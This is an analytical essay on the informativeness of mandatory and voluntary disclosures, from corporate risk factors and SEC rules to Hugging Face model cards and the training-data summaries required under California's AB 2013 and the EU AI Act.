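In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues counted words associated with different kinds of risk to test whether companies' risk factor sections reflect the risks they face. According to the summary by Hope and colleagues, companies with heavy debts wrote more about debt, and companies whose shares had been volatile wrote more about company-specific risks. Companies that used more risk-related words also had more volatile shares afterwards, even after the researchers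 allowed for past volatility. A section can therefore contain a lot of boilerplate and still be informative, because the company chooses which risks to include and how much space to give them.

Hope and colleagues tested whether investors react more to filings with more specific wording. They collected 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011 and measured how far each company's share price moved, in either direction, over the three days around the filing. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with an additional price movement of 0.08 percentage points and about 2% more trading volume. The price effect was detectable but small, since the average movement was about 4%. Sums of money and dates contributed most, while the names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect as a group.

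Hope and colleagues tested whether companies that write specific risk factors are also ones whose shares react more to any filing. They compared each company's specificity score from 2006 with price movements around its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factor sections. They found no relationship, which makes that explanation less likely.

They also found that companies with higher research spending, which have more to lose if competitors learn their plans, wrote less specific risk factors. The link between specificity and investors' reactions appeared only among companies that reported no research spending. That is a reason for caution about AI developers, which spend heavily on research and guard the details.

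Analysts also seemed to benefit from specific risk factors. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to give a main forecast of a share's value, along with an optimistic and a pessimistic one. A wide gap between the last two should mean the main forecast is more likely to be wrong. In 627 cases that Hope and colleagues collected by hand, this held for companies with the most specific risk factors but not reliably for those with the least specific. The sample was small and came from one bank.

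Experiments can isolate the effect of wording, which studies of real filings cannot. In *Fruitless effort?* (2025), nonprofessional investors read material about a company that included either no account of how it managed its risks, a generic account or a specific one. They judged the company more favourably with the specific account than with none. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports that specific details about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. Specific details about the consequences did not have the same effect. Specificity therefore brings a company some commercial benefit, depending on which facts it specifies.

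### Changes from one year to the next

Because companies reuse so much text, a change in wording can signal that something has happened. Brown and Tucker studied the section in which managers discuss the year's results and found that companies with larger changes in their business rewrote more of it. Share prices also reacted more strongly to filings with more rewriting. But over about ten years, rewriting declined even as the section grew longer, and the price reaction weakened. Brown and Tucker took this as a sign that the section was becoming less useful.

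Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, studied quarterly and annual reports filed between 1995 and 2014 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found no significant price reaction when companies filed heavily revised reports, but shares in the companies that had changed their text most did worse over the following year. An investor who bought shares in companies with little-changed reports and bet against those with the most-changed ones would have earned an extra 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, after adjustment for standard risk measures. For changes to the risk-factor section, the figure reached 1.88 points a month, or more than 22% a year.

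Even a slight change in a filing can be meaningful, as in the report that the medical-products company Baxter filed in February 2010. A year earlier, Baxter had warned of possible "additional charges" relating to its Colleague infusion pump. In the new report, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned the FDA 71% more often. The share price hardly moved after the filing. About two months later, the New York Times reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter had to recall the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

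In a 2026 paper, the investment firm Research Affiliates reported that the Jaccard similarity between Citigroup's annual report and the previous year's fell from 0.72 for 2006 to 0.50 for 2007, when the bank added a section on its exposure to real estate. Four other large US banks changed their reports only modestly. Research Affiliates chose this case already knowing about the financial crisis, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the method gives false alarms.

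Brown and Tucker found an immediate reaction that weakened over the years, while Cohen and colleagues found none. The two studies also explain the weak reaction differently. Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that the information was there and investors missed it, and the later price falls favour this explanation. Download records from the SEC's website also support it. The later price falls were smaller when a larger share of investors had downloaded both the new report and the previous year's, and so could have compared them. Investors also did better when the text itself compared the year with the one before.

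Expert readers with money at stake overlooked warnings in public documents for months. According to research that Cohen and colleagues cite, people downloaded the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after filing, although investors can also get reports elsewhere. Even an expert must notice an added word like "substantial" before recognising its importance. Readers of a revised AI safety framework must also notice what changed, usually without a data vendor or an automated trading system to compare the versions for them.

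### How liability encourages both warnings and vagueness

Cohen and colleagues used software to judge the tone of the revised passages and found that 86% of the changes were negative. They suggest that this is partly because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. In September 2015, for example, investors sued the online furniture retailer Wayfair because its risk factors did not name its competitor Overstock. A company that knows of a specific problem therefore has a legal reason to mention it.

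But the law also rewards broad warnings. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company sued over a wrong forecast can often have the case dismissed early if it published the forecast with "meaningful cautionary language". The congressional report on the act stated that boilerplate would not be enough. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) examined how judges applied this standard in 144 lawsuits. Judges were less likely to find risk factor disclosures inadequate when the disclosures were longer and less specific.

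The judges' opinions help explain this result. They most often found a warning inadequate because the company had omitted an important risk. A vague warning covers more possible events than a precise one, and a long list is less likely to leave out an important risk. One judge noted in Motorola's favour that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". In another case, the court approved a company's wording because it was almost identical to text that an appeals court had already accepted. Such decisions give other companies a good reason to copy the same sentences.

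The SEC's own reviews seem to have a similar effect, despite its criticism of generic text. In a sample of 33,725 annual reports, about 4.8% drew an SEC letter about their risk factors. Companies whose wording was closer to that of others in their industry were less likely to receive one. Cazier and colleagues suggest that SEC reviewers, who specialise by industry, treat what most companies write as normal. Lack of specificity was the most common complaint in the letters, but reviewers rarely asked for less text. In 200 letters that Cazier and colleagues read, reviewers asked the company to add a risk in 57 and to remove one in only seven.

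Both findings are correlations, and the first covers only companies that shareholders had sued. But together they suggest that generic wording lowered both *L* and *p* from the earlier comparison, where *L* is the liability that comes with a specific answer and *p* is the chance that an official objects to a generic one. Accounting firms make copying easier. A director at one of the four largest firms told Cazier and colleagues that the firm kept a database of risk factors and SEC letters to help clients draft their own risk factors.

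Companies also tend to keep warnings they no longer need. Nelson and Pritchard, cited by Cohen and colleagues, found that companies revised their cautionary language more when the danger of lawsuits was greater but did not remove it when the danger passed. Deleting a warning that later proves relevant could cost a company far more than keeping an unnecessary one.

Boilerplate can grow in the same documents whose changes predict falling share prices. Companies cover ordinary risks with a standard warning that stays in place for years. When a specific problem arises, they change the text because they fear a lawsuit over an omission more than they value the convenience of the old wording. Without that fear, the standard text might never change. AI developers face less of this pressure under California's SB 53 than listed companies do, because only the state's Attorney General can sue.

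### The SEC's 2020 rule

In 2020, the SEC tried to reduce generic risk factors directly. Its amended rule took effect on 9 November of that year and made four changes:

- Companies must disclose "material" risks, where the old rule asked for the "most significant" ones.
- They must group risks under relevant headings.
- They must put risks that could apply to any company at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".
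- If the section exceeds 15 pages, they must add a summary of no more than two pages.

The law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2023) describes these measures as a mixture of requirements and incentives. A company can avoid writing a summary by keeping the section short, and having to label text as generic might embarrass it into cutting some. But the rule did not ban or penalise boilerplate. It allowed companies to keep it under that heading and left them to decide which risks were material.

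The SEC took the same approach to information about employees in *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), which contains the rule. Many investors and advocacy groups had asked for specific figures, such as staff turnover and the numbers of full-time and part-time workers. The SEC declined to require these figures from every company, arguing that companies differ too much and that flexibility would produce more meaningful disclosure. It kept a requirement to state the total number of employees where that is material. The evidence on consumer forms gives some reason to doubt the SEC's argument, since fixed questions with numerical answers left firms less room for stock text.

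Deloitte and the University of Southern California's Marshall School of Business have tracked the rule's effects on risk factors since it began. Their first review covered 88 large companies that had filed by early February 2021 and found that risk factors were getting longer, contrary to the SEC's aim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023). Their second report, in November 2021, used the word "limited" in its title to describe adoption of the rule.

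These reviews do not prove that the rule failed. They had no comparison group of companies exempt from it, and the first filings came during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave almost every company something to add. Length is also a poor measure of boilerplate, because some of the later growth reflects new subjects such as climate change and AI. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a later review in the same series in which 20% of companies disclosed three or more AI-related risks. A better test would compare the share of stock phrases before and after November 2020, and check whether companies moved their generic risks under the new heading or just added the heading to a longer list.

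Even a well-designed heading would not change companies' legal incentives. Court decisions still favoured long, unspecific warnings, and the rule did not protect companies that deleted one.

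## Audits of model cards on Hugging Face

Most model cards on Hugging Face are voluntary, unlike the risk factors in company filings. No regulator reviews them, and many of their writers aren't selling anything. These cards show what developers do with a template when nobody requires them to complete it.

### How a card gets written

Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files that other people can usually download. If the folder contains a text file named README.md, the website displays it as the model's card. A header in the file holds short labels for details such as the licence, language and task, and developers can write whatever they like below it.

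Hugging Face also offers an official template. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, counted 39 fields in it, including the developer's name, training data, out-of-scope uses and environmental impact. About a third are optional. If a developer fills in the template with Hugging Face's software and leaves a field blank, the software prints "More information needed".

Many cards come from training software instead. Developers often take an existing model and fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller dataset. When the training ends, Hugging Face's library can generate a card automatically. It inserts the name of the original model, the latest test scores and a list of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Under the headings for the model's description, its intended uses and limitations, and its data, the library prints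 "More information needed". It also adds a hidden comment with a request to proofread and complete the card. If the developer ignores the comment, the card gives the learning rate but doesn't explain what the model is for.

This placeholder shows that the field is empty, unlike the template's stock sentence on risks. But a program that only checks for headings or counts words could treat both fields as complete.

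### Which fields developers complete

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. They found cards for 32,111 (42.8%). Their text also gives the share as 44.2%, which doesn't match the counts. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to identify the subject of each section, then calculated how many cards covered each subject:

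| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually wrote something about how they had trained the model but seldom discussed its limitations. After controlling for model type, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by almost 0.3 points.

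Training software probably generated much of the text about training. Liang and colleagues list "The following hyperparameters were used during training" as a typical sentence, and Hugging Face's library uses the same line to introduce its list of settings. The evidence is stronger for the sections on environmental impact, where 542 of 639 matched the standard text of two automatic tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain.

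Keywords show whether a card mentions a subject, but not whether it tells the reader anything useful, so Liang and colleagues also grouped similar sentences by theme. Among cards with a limitations section, 30.1% discussed weaknesses in the data and 27.2% discussed weaknesses in the model. Disclaimers, such as a sentence making third parties responsible for reducing risks from their use of the model, appeared in 11.6% of limitations sections overall, but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most-downloaded models. The limitations sections for these 100 models also discussed data and model weaknesses more often, in just over half of cases. As in company filings, protective language and real information appeared in the same documents.

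Kadasi and colleagues had people read the cards, which is slower but more reliable than a keyword search. They chose the 500 most-downloaded of 1,207 models that sort text into positive, negative and neutral. Four annotators marked each of the template's 39 fields as having full, partial or no information, making about 78,000 judgements, and the majority decided. Most fields were blank:

| Field | Cards with no information |
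|---|---|
| Out-of-scope uses | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Recommendations | 96% |
| Direct uses | 85% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Training settings | 59% |

These cards omitted information far more often than they gave generic information. Either nearly all of them lacked even the official template's ready-made recommendation, or the annotators did not count it as information. Some models also lacked essential facts. For 23% of the models, the output was a code such as "LABEL_0", with nothing to indicate whether it meant positive or negative.

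A smaller review, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), found much better coverage. It scored 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects, marking each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's inner workings.

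Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation information in over 90% of cards, while the earlier study by Liang and colleagues found it in 15.4%. Mamirov and colleagues say only that their sample covered diverse model types, sizes and uses. If they favoured well-known models, they would have found fuller cards. Liang and colleagues removed tables before analysing the text, which may have hidden some test results. Neither figure is a safe estimate for Hugging Face as a whole today.

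Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 section names in the documents they reviewed. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even licence information appeared under eight. The optional template has not let readers compare documents field by field, as a template is supposed to.

### From original models to derivatives

By 2025, cards had become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million Hugging Face models they studied in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Software that writes cards automatically may account for part of the increase, because developers who use it get a card without deciding to write one. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

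Laufer and colleagues also built family trees of models, using the "parent" model that developers usually record in the header, and compared each model's card with its parent's. On average, the parent's card was about twice as long. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

These phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), but not in those of merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues infer that the text came from particular software libraries. The search gives only a rough count of automatically generated cards, because it misses cards if the developer deleted the comment and includes cards if the developer rewrote everything else but left the comment in.

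Models with the same parent also had cards and labels that resembled each other more than they resembled the parent's. If each developer had copied the parent's card and made a few random changes, the cards would probably have been more similar to the parent's. Shared software could produce this pattern by putting the same sentences into every card, but so could developers making similar changes for their own reasons.

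A shorter card isn't always worse. Someone who fine-tunes a well-documented model could link to the original card and describe only the new data and the results of retesting the model, which are needed because fine-tuning can alter how a model behaves. Laufer and colleagues measured length and stock phrases, so their results do not show how many short cards meet that standard.

Their data on licences reveal a different problem, which is that a short, specific label can still be wrong, as many app privacy labels were. The parent and child models had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 pairs, and the child's licence tended to be less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its terms, which restrict some uses. When developers changed that licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains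 those restrictions. Someone who trusted the new label could unknowingly break the original terms.

### Hobby projects and popular models

Many of the models in these audits have hardly any users. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2.67 million repositories in February 2026. They removed those less than about six months old or smaller than 300 megabytes, which left 967,002. Only 66,909 of these (7%) had two or more likes. Kadasi and colleagues identified 1,207 models in the sentiment study, and the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of the downloads.

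Figures for the whole site are weak evidence of what a commercial developer would do under a legal duty to disclose, because they count every card equally. A student who leaves a practice model's card blank hides nothing from a customer, but gets the same weight as a company whose model runs in thousands of products. The cards of the most-downloaded models are a better comparison, though most of those also lacked a limitations section in 2022.

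Wu and colleagues ranked 66,909 models by downloads and compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%. The median card length was 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. The top group's cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and to GitHub, a site for sharing code. But card lengths overlapped a lot, so a randomly chosen card from the top group would be longer than one from the bottom group only about 65% of the time.

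The researchers measured 31 features of each repository, including the number of tables, lists and images in the card, but not whether the card described the model's weaknesses. Popular and unpopular models differed little, if at all, in how often their labels included test results or named a dataset. A long card with plenty of code helps a user run a model, which is probably why many developers write one, but it may not help the user decide whether the model is safe or suitable.

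It is also unclear whether better cards attract users or popular models attract better cards. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared the models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for 16 of the 42 models, while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. For the other 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

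Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within the three weeks after both uploads. The experiment provides some evidence that a good card can attract users, but not that it reliably does.

Each card took the employee about 40 minutes to write. The earlier comparison left out this time because it is trivial next to a lawsuit, but it may be all that matters to a hobbyist. A developer with no legal worries and no customers to lose can still prefer the automatic card because it takes no time. Empty answers on Hugging Face are therefore weak evidence that developers want to hide something, and better evidence that they tend to leave default text in place when they have no reason to replace it.

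### Reported and measured performance

Kadasi and colleagues also tried to check whether the test scores in the cards were accurate. About 60% of the 500 models reported no score. The researchers ran the models that reported a suitable score on public collections of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. About 88% of the models tested did worse than their cards reported, and the researchers concluded that these models' authors had overstated performance.

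The two scores usually came from different data, so that conclusion does not follow. Almost none of the cards described the data behind the reported score in detail, so Kadasi and colleagues could not repeat the original test. A model can do well on the text it was built for and badly on other text. One model in the study, designed for German, ranked 12th in downloads but 266th for accuracy on the easier examples in a collection of English tweets, a ranking that does not measure how well it handles German.

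Still, a buyer would face the same difficulty as the researchers. Nobody can check a score, even one as specific as 0.83, or compare it with another without knowing which test produced it. A template could solve this by asking for the name and version of the test data next to the score.

A card's completeness was also a poor guide to the model's quality. Kadasi and colleagues found that models with more complete cards tended to have more downloads, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the correlation between completeness and accuracy was never above about 0.23 on any test set.

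### Cards written by language models

Training software can report only what it recorded during training. A language model can also read a research paper and write prose for the remaining fields. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built a system that works as follows:

1. The system collects the text files in a model's repository, such as its code and configuration files, along with any research paper about it.
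2. It sends them to a language model with an empty template that explains what belongs in each field.
3. The instructions tell the language model to use only those files, to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files do not contain an answer.
4. The language model writes the whole card.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate process in *MetaGAI*. They split each paper and its related web pages into short passages, and a language model rated how relevant each passage was to each field. Three other models each independently drafted an answer from the highest-rated passages, with a supporting quotation. A larger model then checked the drafts against the sources and combined the correct parts.

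Zhang and colleagues used this process to create 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets. They then asked ten language models to write the same cards from the research paper alone. The best one left out 21% of the fields that were filled in the reference cards for models. Across all ten, coverage was good for basic details and test results but below half for ethical considerations.

Completeness and quality often diverged. GPT-5-Mini received the second-highest quality score for model cards, 4.28 out of 5, but filled only 22% of the expected fields. Gemma-3-27B filled 73% and scored 3.94. A regulator would therefore rank the two differently depending on whether it checked only for blank fields or read only the completed text. Language models wrote the reference cards and gave the quality scores, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

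The first-stage drafts from the three models were most alike in fields such as ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence, since different models produced similar placeholder text when the sources did not cover a subject. The drafts differed more where the sources were rich, because each model picked out different details. When several models write nearly the same boilerplate, the reason may be that there was nothing to report.

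Toma and colleagues asked a language model to rearrange 48 existing model cards to fit a standard template without adding anything, and to write "Not available" where the original had no answer. The model kept a median of 94% of the information, but it also added boilerplate. In 15 cards it added unsupported text on ethical considerations, and in ten cards it copied the template's own description of that field. In another 15 cases it invented or expanded the list of intended users, often with a phrase that would fit almost any model, such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators".

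This could make empty cards harder to spot. A reader who sees "More information needed" knows that the developer left the field blank. If a language model replaces the placeholder with a fluent paragraph on responsible use, the reader learns nothing more but may think the developer has considered the matter.

### Whether automation makes cards more accurate

The strongest argument for automatic cards is that software can copy facts that people forget or mistype. A training library, for example, can record the learning rate it used. The audits give this argument some support. Of the fields listed above, training settings were filled in most often on the sentiment models' cards, and automatic tools wrote most of the environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found. Without those tools, many of the cards would probably have contained no such figures.

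None of these audits compared the copied settings with training logs, so they do not show how often the settings were right. Direct copying should be reliable, though a developer can change the model afterwards and forget to update the card. The larger weakness is that the software can copy settings such as the learning rate, but not how often the model makes mistakes on a particular hospital's patients, which a hospital needs to know when choosing one.

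Language models fill in more fields but introduce errors, including errors in the training settings. Toma and colleagues had their system write new cards for the same 48 models. A jury of language models judged 26 of the cards entirely correct and found one to three faulty sections in each of the other 22. Only about 2% of all sections were faulty, but around 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as wrong dataset sizes and training settings, which automation is supposed to get right.

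Some of the sources contradicted each other. The generated card for Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, cited the research paper and listed 80 audio input channels, but the model's configuration file gave 128. A sensible system would avoid this kind of mistake by copying numbers directly from such files and using a language model only for prose.

The error rate is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also part of the jury, and Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's verdicts by hand. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the study tested unusually well-documented models, selected from the 1,000 most popular on the site, whose original cards had at least 1,000 words. The error rate could be higher for ordinary fine-tuned models, which offer much less material to work from.

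Removing the research papers showed how important that material was. Of the 48 models, 26 had a paper. Without it, the system had too little information to write about ethical considerations for 18 of the 26, or to make recommendations for 20. It was right to leave those sections blank, because a language model cannot supply results for a safety test that nobody ran.

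## Documents published under binding AI disclosure rules

California and the EU now require developers to publish an account of their training data. Unlike the cards on Hugging Face, which were voluntary, these accounts show how AI companies respond to a legal duty. One way to check whether a sentence in them is informative is to ask whether a competitor could publish it unchanged.

### California's training-data statements

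OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems in fewer than 300 words. In the version online in August 2026, OpenAI gave these answers to the main items in AB 2013:

| Item | OpenAI's answer | Could a competitor use it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Yes |
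| Purpose | To help its systems "better understand human language and the world" | Yes |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Yes, if it trains large models |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain | Yes |
| Purchase or licence | Partnerships with third parties, with no mention of purchases or licences | Yes |
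| Personal information | Some data "may include" it | Yes |
| Processing | "A variety of techniques" | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Used | Yes |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing | No |
| First use | 2021 | No |

Tokens are the words, parts of words or other small units into which developers divide data.

Only the two dates are specific to OpenAI, and they are also the easiest answers for an outsider to question. OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained largely on web text, in 2020, a year before the stated date of first use. That date may still be correct if it refers only to systems covered by the act, which are those released since 2022, but OpenAI does not explain it.

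Shen and colleagues reviewed the first documents in January 2026 and found that Google had published one brief statement for products from Ads and Search to YouTube and Gemini. Google wrote that its datasets may include copyrighted material and "are used under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". That wording covers both licensed and unlicensed data, so a copyright owner cannot tell which applies. Google also stated that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information, while OpenAI wrote only that some of its datasets may.

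Anthropic's statement was the most detailed of the three. Shen and colleagues found that it tried to cover every item in the statute and gave some information on how the company acquires and processes data. They still concluded that none of the three statements was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. All three companies were answering the same questions, so the difference in detail shows how much discretion the law gives them.

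A sentence can also be unique to one company and still be uninformative. Inflection AI (2025), a smaller developer, writes in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* that its datasets further a mission to build models that combine "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". Few competitors could write that, but it describes the company's marketing rather than its data. The company lists its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a description many other developers could use.

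Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), a law firm's guide, offered developers a questionnaire and a template for first drafts of their disclosures. After the law took effect, PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic closely followed the statute's "high-level summary" wording and gave no details of individual datasets. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), observed that many developers seemed to have been waiting for the largest firms to publish, and expected these developers to model their own statements on what those firms published.

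Employers' anti-discrimination policies came to count as compliance in a similar way, but Goodwin's remark is only a forecast.

### How "a description" became "a high-level summary"

The first version of AB 2013 would have required more than the version that became law. Shen and colleagues traced the bill through the legislature and found that its supporters wanted it to solve many different problems. The Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data a product was built on. The judiciary committee hoped the bill would reduce bias and false outputs and make privacy and copyright easier to handle. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know about the data behind tools that might evaluate them.

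Opponents objected that key terms were vague, that the duties might not be technically feasible and that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets. In response, legislators made the disclosure duty vaguer by changing "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary". They later let developers give the number of data points as a general range, added exemptions for uses such as operating aircraft, and limited the bill to generative AI.

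Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why such laws fall short. One is the *specification gap*, a mismatch between a law's aims and the information it requires. For example, an illustrator may want to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on one of her drawings. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that a summary published under AB 2013 may give her a dataset source and a collection period to check, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. She would need a service where she could submit the drawing and find out whether it was used. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one, so even a complete and honest summary would not answer her question.

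AB 2013 requires disclosure but names no enforcer, so Shen and colleagues expect the Attorney General to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and could obtain only an injunction or restitution. A copyright owner has more to gain by suing for infringement, and a detailed disclosure could help with that suit.

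By the earlier cost comparison, a fine that small would outweigh the risk of a costly lawsuit only if a court counted many violations, and AB 2013 contains no rule for counting them.

Their third term, the *impact gap*, concerns what happens after an accurate disclosure. Customers can pressure a developer only if they have an alternative. If every model that writes news well was trained on copyrighted articles, disclosing this doesn't help a customer who objects to the practice choose between them. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can explain them to the public. They also recommend a common format and a single website for all the documents.

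The compliance analysis covers only a few companies in the law's first weeks, but the sentence it quotes from OpenAI's statement in January was still there in August.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued in federal court in 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First, Shen and colleagues report. The complaint calls the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how xAI trains its models.

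A federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and the company appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California defended the judge's decision by citing "an important governmental interest" in transparency. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the judge's decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remained in force.

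The statements already online weaken xAI's trade-secret argument. OpenAI's statement reveals very little about its methods, because a competitor could have written the same sentences. If the law requires no more than that, xAI can comply without revealing much. If it requires more, xAI's objection is stronger, but other developers' statements are probably inadequate. An appeal over a temporary block may not settle how much the law requires.

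### The first EU summaries

The EU requires providers of AI models to summarize their training content in a fixed template, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that don't comply. In January 2026, before the fines applied, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four summaries from other providers and a file from Microsoft that resembled one.

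To grade these, they divided the template into 242 checks. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details became two checks, one for each. Each answer received 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and important questions carried more weight. "Transparency" combined clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. "Usefulness" combined how easily readers could get the document and how well they could understand it.

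| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The Phi-4 file was titled "Data Summary", and nothing in it identified it as the document the AI Act requires. Several sections were missing. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This does not answer the question, and almost any company could write the same.

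Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, however, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary. The document scored low because it was poor, not because Microsoft missed a deadline. Providers of such older models may be unable to recover some of the facts. The European Commission tells them in its *General FAQ* to state and justify any gaps, which would give readers more information than Microsoft's sentence did.

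The four providers with good scores had less to lose by being specific than the largest developers did. SpeakLeash is an open collaboration, and the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face publish their models openly. Bria AI is a commercial company, but it reported training only on licensed data, so few of the questions applied to it, and the scoring method ignores those that don't apply. Using licensed data also gave Bria AI a reason to advertise its sources, like the high-quality seller in the unravelling argument who gains by proving quality.

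Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a low score does not prove a breach of the law. They also had to judge correctness largely from the documents themselves, so a detailed false answer could have scored well.

The largest developers were meanwhile avoiding the form altogether. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed a stricter template, criticized the official template for accepting broad ranges for dataset sizes and said that major providers were not meeting even this standard. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. It reported that some developers had published a paragraph or two on training data elsewhere in their documentation.

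### After the fines began

The documents began to appear as the enforcement date approached. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026, about three months after releasing the model in the EU. It dated its GPT-5.2 summary a day later, more than seven months after that model's release. GPT-6 Astra came out once fines were possible, and OpenAI finished its summary the day before release.

Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin has continued to grade the summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries by 7 August. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 by 2 December, and the group had graded 64 of them. In August the group could find only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published summaries.

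| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A or A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ or A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C or C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C or C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

The threat of fines therefore seems to have led more providers to file summaries, but not to match the quality of those the early volunteers filed. Some providers may also have needed the time to understand a new form. Ten summaries received at least a B+ on both measures, and none came from a company in the bottom six rows of the table.

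The count of 46 missing summaries across all providers is preliminary because a provider does not need a separate summary for every variant of a model. The group was unsure, for example, whether OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 Luna also covers GPT-5.6 Sol. Google uses one document for a whole family of models, and the group objects that this hides differences in how Google trained them. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models within a family, and these often differ in important ways.

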